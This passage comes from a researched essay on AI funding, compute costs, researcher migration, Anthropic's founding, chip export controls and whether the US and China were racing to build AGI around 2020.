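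*DeepMind's mounting losses* gives the 2018 revenue and the expenses for 2018 and 2019, and TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021) gives the 2020 expenses. The profits, losses and later revenues come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report* (2020), which covers 2019, and from the next year's report. Interest and tax help explain why revenue minus expenses doesn't quite equal the last row. Staff costs were £473 million in 2019, about two-thirds of that year's expenses.

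DeepMind's first profit, in 2020, is weak evidence that Google's acquisition of the lab was paying off, although City AM's *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time* took it as the first sign of this. DeepMind's only customers were Alphabet and its subsidiaries, which paid it for research and development, and companies in the same group can set such prices largely as they like. DeepMind's revenue tripled that year while its expenses rose only 9 percent, and it did not explain the jump in revenue. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported a suggestion that the cause was creative accounting.

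Alphabet also covered DeepMind's earlier losses, writing off about $1.5 billion of the laboratory's debt, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020). Alphabet could support DeepMind as a lender one year and as a customer the next, but DeepMind depended on it either way. DeepMind's expenses are therefore a better guide than its losses to how much research Alphabet was paying for.

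DeepMind's expenses rose by 26 percent in 2019, with Microsoft's investment coming halfway through the year, and more slowly in 2020. There is no sign in these figures that Alphabet responded to the investment by giving DeepMind more money. This is weak evidence about Alphabet as a whole, because DeepMind's accounts exclude Google Brain and the pandemic may have held back spending. But it is a reason not to assume that whenever one laboratory got a new budget, its rivals immediately increased theirs.

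### Why most AI investment had nothing to do with AGI

Companies and investors put $67.9 billion into AI worldwide in 2020, 40 percent more than in 2019, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2021* by Daniel Zhang and colleagues. This total combines private investment, public share offerings, minority stakes and acquisitions, so it does not measure how much was spent on the race to build general AI. Private investment rose by only 9.3 percent, so most of the growth came from the other kinds of deal, above all acquisitions. The report's examples include Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, and Capgemini's purchase of Altran, an engineering consultancy.

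When one company buys another, the money goes to the acquired company's former owners, and none of it has to pay for research. Mellanox's equipment helped connect GPUs into large clusters, but it would have done that under its old owners too.

Private investment is a closer measure of funding for new work, but little of it went to anyone trying to build general AI. Drug discovery, including cancer and molecular research, received the most, with more than $13.8 billion, over four times as much as in 2019. A program that screens molecules for a new medicine is narrow AI. Autonomous vehicles came next with $4.5 billion, followed by education technology with $4.1 billion.

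The two leading laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, barely figure in the $67.9 billion total for 2020. Alphabet funded DeepMind internally, and such transfers don't count as investment deals. OpenAI made its first deal with Microsoft in 2019 and its second in March 2021, so neither fell in 2020. DeepMind's expenses for 2020 were about $1 billion at that year's exchange rate. Even if OpenAI had spent Microsoft's entire $1 billion that year, the two laboratories' combined spending would have equaled only about 3 percent of the total.

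The national shares of private investment have the same limitation:

| | Private AI investment in 2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $23.6 billion | 56% |
| China | $9.9 billion | 23% |
| United Kingdom | $1.9 billion | 5% |
| All others | about $6.8 billion | 16% |

American AI companies attracted more than twice as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2020. These figures leave out government spending, which is especially important in China. They also don't reliably show where the most advanced research was done. DeepMind, for example, was in London, but Britain's $1.9 billion did not include its budget.

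### From millions to a hundred billion

Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in 2022 that the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that revenue before investing again.

Michael Wetter, who handles corporate deals at Microsoft, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including investments, data centers and hosting, would pass $100 billion by the end of June 2026. That is a hundred times the 2019 investment and about 20,000 times the $5 million cost of GPT-3's final run. It is also at least ten times what Sutskever had expected to be enough for AGI, though his estimate covered only hardware. OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of computing from Azure.

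These totals overstate the growth in research, because much of the equipment handles customers' requests instead of training new models. Comparing single training runs would be fairer, but OpenAI stopped publishing the size and training compute of its leading models with GPT-4 in 2023. Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which is at least nine times the highest estimate for GPT-3 from three years earlier.

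### Who could no longer take part

Universities had begun to fall behind before the bills reached these sizes, for a reason Sutskever explained to Musk in 2017. Large computer clusters had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at the same time. Google could try more ideas than a university, but both could run experiments of about the same size, and Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. Then several groups learned to run one experiment on hundreds of GPUs. This allowed experiments 100 times bigger than a single machine could run in about the same time, and it made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

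Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000–20,000, while OpenAI had 600. DeepMind gave each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. Sutskever was guessing at his rivals' resources while asking for money, so he had reason to overstate the gap. But even if Google Brain had only a fifth of the GPUs he estimated, it would still have had more than 30 times as many as OpenAI.

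Universities could not afford to train GPT-3. The US National Science Foundation's grants for small computer science projects were about half a million dollars over up to three years, so the final training run alone would have cost as much as ten of them. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large companies and elite universities increased their presence at the leading AI conferences, while less prestigious universities lost ground. They attributed this to unequal access to computing power, but companies were also hiring professors during those years, which would have had a similar effect.

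Small companies faced the same computing prices as universities but lacked their public funding. The smallest projects in Fitzgerald and colleagues' survey could not plausibly have paid for a training run like GPT-3's. American export controls later restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, even for those that could afford them.

Groups outside the leading labs could still train models of similar size, but later. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained a language model called BLOOM on a public supercomputer near Paris, using computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, which had appeared two years earlier.

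## Where the researchers were and how they moved

When Kevin Scott asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion in 2019, he was worried about a lack of talent as well as machines. A company can get chips within months of ordering them, but learning to train a very large network takes years. Nobody keeps a register of people who have learned it, and the best count of AI researchers for 2020 comes from the author lists of a single conference.

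### What MacroPolo counted

The Global AI Talent Tracker, announced in June 2020, traced where authors at the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) had studied and where they worked (Paulson Institute, 2020). NeurIPS is one of the most selective conferences in the field. Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee did the research at MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute, a Chicago organization concerned with relations between the United States and China.

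NeurIPS had accepted 1,428 of 6,614 papers, or 21.6 percent. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the team drew 175 of the accepted papers at random and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. The team used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. "Top-tier" meant approximately the top 20 percent, which is about the acceptance rate. The sample therefore represents researchers whose papers were in the top fifth of submissions to one conference, not the top fifth of all AI researchers. Each author counted equally, whether a student who helped with an experiment or the professor in charge.

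Because MacroPolo sampled papers and not individual people, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence depends on the number of papers:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 175) ≈ 0.07

This matches the 7 percent margin of error that MacroPolo reports in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). In that study, American institutions have nearly 60 percent of the top-tier researchers, Chinese institutions 10.6 percent and European ones 10.2 percent. The American lead is far larger than the margin of error, but the difference between China and Europe is much too small to mean anything.

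Much of the American lead was due to researchers from abroad. More of the authors had earned their first degrees in China than in any other country. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* confirms that their share was 29 percent. Only 34 percent of them were in China, while about 56 percent were in the United States. Of those who had finished graduate school in America, 88 percent stayed. The top institutions included Google, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Microsoft Research, according to a New York Times article reposted by Low (2020). Tsinghua and Peking University were the only Chinese institutions in the top 25.

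These figures cover the pool from which the leading laboratories recruited, and are a poor guide to the laboratories themselves. OpenAI's 120 researchers would make up very little of such a sample, and the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together rarely write conference papers.

### How the shares changed

MacroPolo repeated the study with 867 authors from the 2022 conference and closed in 2025. Damien Ma, who had worked on the original project, and Binyi Yang then produced a third edition, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). They used AI tools to trace 10,280 authors, about 40 percent of everyone with a paper at the 2025 conference. Their 2022 figures differ somewhat from MacroPolo's, apparently because they come from a larger sample. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) restates MacroPolo's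 workplace shares for both of its editions.

| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie | 2025, Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |

The number of researchers in America appears to have grown even as the American share fell. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the total number of NeurIPS authors as 9,617 in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. If the authors whom Ma and Yang couldn't trace were spread across countries in the same proportions as the others, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400.

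The third edition depends on authors who keep structured profiles of their education and employment, which is a weakness. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA* reports that The Economist provided a check by applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025. Half of the authors had started out in China and 37 percent of the researchers were based there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Those shares are a little lower than Ma and Yang's, but the change since 2019 is just as clear.

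Neither study can correct for companies keeping their research secret. Peking University replaced Google as the leading institution between 2022 and 2025, but a company that publishes fewer papers falls in such a ranking even if none of its researchers leave.

### The visa restrictions of 2020

On 29 May 2020 President Trump signed a proclamation that barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions supporting "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. It exempted undergraduates. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it. A second proclamation, in June, suspended several kinds of work visa, including the H-1B that many technology companies rely on. The restrictions on students outlasted Trump's first term, and InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI*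 (2026) describes them as still in force.

Politicians were also discussing much broader bans, and MacroPolo calculated the effects of some of them, assuming everyone affected went home. Rescinding visas for Chinese students alone would have cut the number of top-tier AI students in the United States by 32 percent. Sending home every researcher from China, both students and employees, would have cut the number of top-tier researchers in the United States by 29 percent. About 17 of every 100 top-tier researchers in the world would have moved, leaving about 42 in the United States and 28 in China.

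Those are almost exactly the shares that MacroPolo measured in 2022, although there had been no mass expulsion and few researchers had left. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers from China in the 2019 sample who were working at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had found a similar pattern before the restrictions: through 2018, nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in America stayed for at least five years.

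The shares changed because the conference grew and so many of the new authors worked in China. In 2019, people with Chinese first degrees made up 27 percent of the authors at American institutions, which in turn had 59 percent of all authors. By 2022 those figures were 38 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and 42 percent. Multiplying them gives the share of all top-tier authors who had studied in China and worked for an American institution:

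2019: 0.27 × 0.59 ≈ 16%

2022: 0.38 × 0.42 ≈ 16%

The United States kept its share of this group while the conference nearly doubled in size, which suggests that visa policy had not yet cut off the supply of researchers. But 2022 was early to look for such an effect, since a student turned away in the autumn of 2020 would by then have been only two years into a doctorate.

The 2025 data fit a visa effect better. Of the researchers with Chinese first degrees, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent three years earlier. Ma and Yang think the visa restrictions and China's booming AI industry were probably both responsible. According to InfoCom, Ma told an interviewer that Chinese pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. Pandemic travel bans, scarce flights and a series of failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists also discouraged people from coming to the United States. The visa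 restrictions probably kept some researchers away, but these studies can't separate their effect from that of the other factors. A better test would compare students from the Chinese universities covered by the proclamation with similar students from universities it didn't cover.

### From universities to companies

Researchers were also moving into industry within countries. Stanford HAI's 2021 *AI Index Report* shows that 65 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2019, up from 44.4 percent in 2010. "Industry" includes banks, carmakers and online shops, so most of these graduates were not joining a race to AGI. Many of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had also left universities for companies by 2025. More than half of those at American companies worked for one of seven technology giants, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

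Pay was one attraction. DeepMind's staff costs nearly doubled to £398 million in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019), and reached about £470 million in 2019. That is more than £500,000 for each of the roughly 900 people it employed at the start of 2020. The typical salary was probably much lower, because the total includes other staff-related costs and a few very high earners raise the average. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reports that leading researchers could earn more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft wanted them too.

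OpenAI published less about pay, but as a nonprofit it had to file tax returns. Its return for 2016, which the New York Times reported in 2018, shows that it paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million. Another researcher, Ian Goodfellow, earned more than $800,000 although he had joined only in March. OpenAI spent about $7 million that year on salaries and benefits for its 52 employees, and more than a third of that went to these two researchers. Both had come from Google, and Goodfellow went back there in 2017.

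### Why concentration and movement pull in different directions

Putting the best researchers beside the most computing power should speed up the frontier. Suppose that an organization's output Y depends on its researchers P and its compute K:

Y = √(P × K)

Under this formula, researchers get more done when they have more compute, and compute yields more when more researchers use it. If a company has 90 units of compute, a university has 10, and 100 researchers are split evenly between them, the company produces √(50 × 90) ≈ 67 and the university √(50 × 10) ≈ 22. If 40 researchers then leave the university for the company, the company produces 90 and the university 10. Total output rises by 12 percent, but the company's output, which determines the frontier, rises by 34 percent.

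The formula is only an illustration, and it leaves out teaching. A university that loses its best researchers may train fewer good ones, which would slow everyone down some years later. The formula also leaves out the value of researchers who pursue unfashionable ideas.

Movement between laboratories mostly helps whoever is behind. Someone who has worked on a large training run knows things that never appear in a paper, such as which settings made the run fail and which promising ideas were a waste of time. When that person joins a competitor, the old employer loses a worker but keeps its code and everything the remaining staff know. The competitor avoids repeating its mistakes, so the gap narrows. The leader may respond by working faster, or it may invest less in discoveries that departing staff could take to a competitor.

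California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, but British courts can enforce them. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had bound some of its British staff with such agreements, which lasted up to a year.

It is hard to measure how much knowledge travels this way. In a 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 authors behind the main papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory. Eighty had worked or studied at an American institution. They were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them were now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that they took American methods home, though American universities also admit students who are already unusually good. Of the 271 authors whose careers the study could trace, 145 had never held a position outside China, but they could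 learn from published papers and from colleagues who had been abroad.

### The group that left OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the company's research direction with Sutskever. The group planned a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei told his coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe AGI, and Altman said he looked forward to working together for years. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned a disagreement, but neither side had much reason to make one public.

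The new project was Anthropic, and its founders took a lot of knowledge with them. Lempel's list in an online comment includes Daniela Amodei, who had overseen OpenAI's safety and policy teams, Chris Olah, who had led its work on understanding how neural networks work internally, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who had measured the scaling laws, also joined, though Kaplan had only been a consultant at OpenAI.

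Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group that left OpenAI had believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that something besides scale was needed to make them safe. NDTV reports that he said he differed with OpenAI over vision and approach and thought it better to follow his own. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because they opposed selling products, and noted that he had worked on commercializing GPT-3 himself. Describing the departure as one over safety is therefore fair but incomplete. Amodei headed a competitor by the time he gave these explanations, and his account suits a company that sells its models.

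The first of the two beliefs helps explain why people who worried about safety started another frontier laboratory. If the largest models behave differently from small ones, anyone who wants to study their dangers needs access to them, and a new organization has to build its own. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk. That was nearly as much as OpenAI's nonprofit had ever received in donations, and at least 11 times what it would have cost to rent the computers for GPT-3's final training run.

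Anthropic released its first public model, Claude, on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Its founders had left OpenAI a little over two years earlier and were now competing with it. By February 2026 Anthropic had an estimated value of $380 billion and either had or was approaching 2,500 employees, according to Longterm Wiki.

The split between OpenAI and Anthropic may have slowed progress at the frontier for a while. Anthropic's founders would otherwise have kept improving OpenAI's models, and in the first two years both companies spent effort on work that one could have done alone. OpenAI also had to replace the people who had built GPT-3, though it still had the model, the code and Microsoft's computers. But the founders brought in investors who might never have funded OpenAI, and they gave customers another supplier of advanced models.

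## The United States and China in 2020

Companies owned the leading laboratories in 2020, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found no government aggressively pursuing AGI. Officials in Washington and Beijing still talked about leading the world in AI, and that year the US government used its hold over chip-making to cut off two large Chinese companies. Whether the two states were racing to AGI depends on what each was trying to achieve.

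### What China planned in 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives targets for three dates:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some of it leading the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
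| 2030 | China the primary center of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 22 percent a year until 2025 and 20 percent a year after that, which is fast but common for young industries. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely converts the 2030 target to about $190 billion and compares it with a commercial forecast of $827 billion for the world market that year. He sees the target as normal industrial ambition, since some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person every year. The comparison is rough because Beijing and the forecaster may not count the same businesses. A sales target also doesn't rule out a research program with other aims.

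The State Council wanted AI in factories, hospitals, farms, courts and the armed forces. It also expected AI to help keep society stable by detecting changes in the public mood early. Its research list was more adventurous and included brain-inspired computing, quantum computing, and combinations of people and machines that would approach or exceed human intelligence. One of the dozens of items, "data-driven common AI data models", is probably a translation of the Chinese phrase now used for AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, translates that phrase more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". General AI was thus a research topic, but the State Council set no target for building it.

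In the plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, wanted a first-mover advantage for China, and told civilian and military researchers to share their results. It also conceded that China lacked major original work in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

Companies were to choose their own technical path. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set targets. The industry ministry followed in December 2017 with an action plan for 2018–2020. DigiChina's *Translation* of the plan opens with the aim of speeding up advanced manufacturing. The ministry set measurable goals, such as 96 percent average accuracy in recognizing spoken Chinese.

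### The American response

As of April 2018, the United States had not yet put forward an AI strategy of its own (Defense One, 2018). In February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. It directed federal agencies to prioritize AI research and open more of their data to researchers, but provided no new money.

The US government followed with modest funding. In February 2020 the White House proposed doubling civilian spending on AI research to about $2 billion by 2022. That August the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture announced $140 million over five years for seven university-led institutes, much less than Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Congress then passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of a defense bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research.

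Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era and that China could overtake it within a decade. It proposed raising civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

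Some of the commissioners ran companies that would sell the computing and software the commission wanted the government to buy. They were not neutral judges of how much to spend, though this doesn't make their assessment of China wrong. The commission did not propose a government program to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues report that another congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended one modeled on the Manhattan Project, but not until 2024.

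### Leading in AI, arming with it, and building AGI

Most of what the two governments did before 2021 served overall leadership in AI, meaning more research, more trained people and larger industries than any other country. A country can lead in this sense by using narrow AI well in hospitals and factories, and several countries can gain at once.

Military AI was also narrow. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used image recognition to find vehicles and people in drone footage. Google supplied software for it and withdrew after its employees protested. An army that wants better target recognition has good reason to watch its rival's capabilities, but neither army needs AGI to recognize targets. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races among many countries, with a blurry line between civilian and military uses, because AI is more like electricity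 or the combustion engine than a battleship.

A race to AGI would need a state that wanted AGI and hurried because another state might build it first. There is little public evidence that either the US or the Chinese government was doing this in 2020. Microsoft's competition with Google was the clearer case, because Microsoft's Kevin Scott had told his chief executive that Google was ahead.

People who use the word "race" often don't say which kind of race they mean. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection whose contributors do not share a definition, and it mentions an article that counts five races between the United States and China. Critics of the metaphor argue in *Lawfare* that AI has no clear end point, unlike the space race, which ended with a flag on the Moon.

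### How an AI chip is made

The CNAS article also argued that AI is software, not hardware. That was only partly right, because the software runs on chips that very few companies can make.

The leading designer of AI chips in 2020 was Nvidia, a Californian company with no factories of its own. Its engineers arranged billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, using software that came mostly from three suppliers in the United States. Google also designed AI chips, as did Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment.

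The designer then sends the plans to a factory. Nvidia sent those for the A100, a chip with 54 billion transistors released in May 2020, to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC builds up the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted material. TSMC and Samsung, in South Korea, were the only companies that could make chips of this generation in volume for outside customers.

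Projecting the pattern is called lithography, and it limits how small the circuit can be. The finest detail that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (billionths of a meter) and reach an NA of 1.35. The newer ones use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometers with an NA of 0.33:

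Deep ultraviolet: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometers

Extreme ultraviolet: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometers

A factory with only the older machines can still print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Every extra exposure takes time and adds errors, so fewer of the finished chips work.

Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost more than $100 million each. The light sources come from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego and the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers come mostly from three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

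The United States had leverage over foreign chip factories because no advanced factory could do without American machines and software, and replacing them would have taken years. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department can claim authority over goods made abroad if the maker used certain American technology. If TSMC had refused to comply, it would have risked losing its supply of American machines, spare parts and service.

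### Huawei and SMIC

The Commerce Department first acted against Huawei in May 2019, when it put the company on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American firms may not supply without a license. Huawei could still have the chips it designed made by TSMC, because they contained too little American content to fall under the restriction.

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department expanded the foreign direct product rule so that foreign factories using American equipment needed a license to make chips Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August the department extended the rule to those chips too. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September.

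SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, was the obvious replacement. In September 2020 the Commerce Department told American suppliers that they needed licenses to ship certain equipment to SMIC, because of the risk that the Chinese military would benefit. In December it added SMIC to the Entity List and said it would normally refuse licenses for equipment needed only for chips of the 10-nanometer generation or better. It would consider equipment for older chips case by case. SMIC had also ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, had held up the export license since 2019.

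American officials justified these measures mainly by citing phone networks, espionage and the Chinese military, not AGI. But the controls affected AI, because TSMC had been making the Ascend 910, Huawei's chip for training neural networks. Huawei used 2,048 of these chips to train one of the Chinese models that followed GPT-3. Other Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's A100, so in 2020 the controls did not yet keep China's laboratories from training large models.

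### From two companies to a whole country

Officials learned from the controls on Huawei and SMIC that they could stop a foreign factory from serving a Chinese customer. In October 2022 the Biden administration applied the same method to advanced AI chips for anyone in China, and to the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes the key work to a few officials, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had sat on the National Security Commission. In 2021 the commission had called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

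The new rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and if its speed, in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800. The A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was exactly at the limit for data exchange and just over the limit for calculation speed, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange, which put the A800 and its successor, the H800, under the controls too. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023.

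American policy has since become less consistent. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the US government has not always behaved as if it were in a race.

### Did the controls slow China down?

US export restrictions clearly hurt Huawei. Its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, although some of the fall came from selling its budget phone brand. SMIC could not buy an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but by 2022, sooner than many people expected, it had made 7-nanometer chips by repeated exposure with older equipment. Huawei put such a chip in a phone in 2023. SMIC could not make enough of these chips, or make them cheaply enough, to replace what TSMC had supplied.

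The effect on AI models is harder to see. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China until late 2023. The network had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. Meta's Llama 3.1, which had come out five months earlier, used all of its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion pieces. The usual approximation gives:

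DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Llama 3.1: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek reported better scores than Llama on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. So limiting a company's chips does not necessarily limit its models' ability to the same degree, at least if the company can learn from what others have published. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips, so DeepSeek might have used ten times the compute if it had been able to get the chips.

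American export controls on chips most likely delayed Chinese models somewhat, and the delay probably grew after 2023, when the United States closed the loophole for chips with slower connections. There is no reliable estimate of the delay in months, because nobody can observe the models that Chinese companies would have built without the controls. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each deadline, some bought them through intermediaries, and others rented computing abroad. The controls also gave Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chip makers, which may weaken American leverage in the long run.

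### The case for a race

People who wanted the United States to race reasoned roughly as follows. AGI might be close, and once it exists, it could speed up its own improvement, so a small lead could become very large. Whichever country is ahead at that point could gain lasting military and economic superiority. China's government is authoritarian and wants to lead in AI, so America has to get there first. According to Transformer, ideas like these became popular among Washington officials after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the aim became to slow China by restricting its supply of chips.

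In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also made the argument on safety grounds. He wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up part of it, if necessary, to work on making superintelligence safe, but a country with a rival one month behind would not have that freedom. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes Washington would want to use its lead for safety and China would stand by while its rival approached superintelligence.

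Scholars also disagree about how much a lead is worth. The political scientist James Fearon, in his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could make it safe to strike first against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off any network, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. If he is right, the leader in AI could become much richer than its rival and still be unable to disarm it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival's AI to neutralize its missiles may still consider attacking first.

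There is little evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) nevertheless describes two AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and says neither is meaningfully regulated. The superpowers do compete over chips, industries and weapons, so it is fair to call them rivals, but that doesn't show that both are trying to build AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Transformer adds that the government has not centralized the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would need. China's plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI, and its five-year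 plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop it.

The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Their funding has been small by American standards. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, compared with Microsoft's $13 billion for OpenAI. These companies could still race without orders from Beijing, as OpenAI did without orders from Washington. A government can also change its mind quickly or keep a program secret.

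### The case that rhetoric makes the race

In a 2017 paper, presented the next year, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be harmful even before a race began. Such talk could make researchers and governments less willing to cooperate, and it could start a real race, which would reward cutting corners on safety and might increase the risk of conflict. They suggested that researchers describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

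If American officials believe that China is racing, they spend more and restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials take this as an attempt to hold their country back, so they spend more too. Their spending then confirms what the Americans believed, even if China had not been racing at the start.

There is good evidence that Americans with something to gain spread the story. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that if they restricted innovations such as face recognition, America would fall behind Chinese competitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall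 and colleagues quote, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

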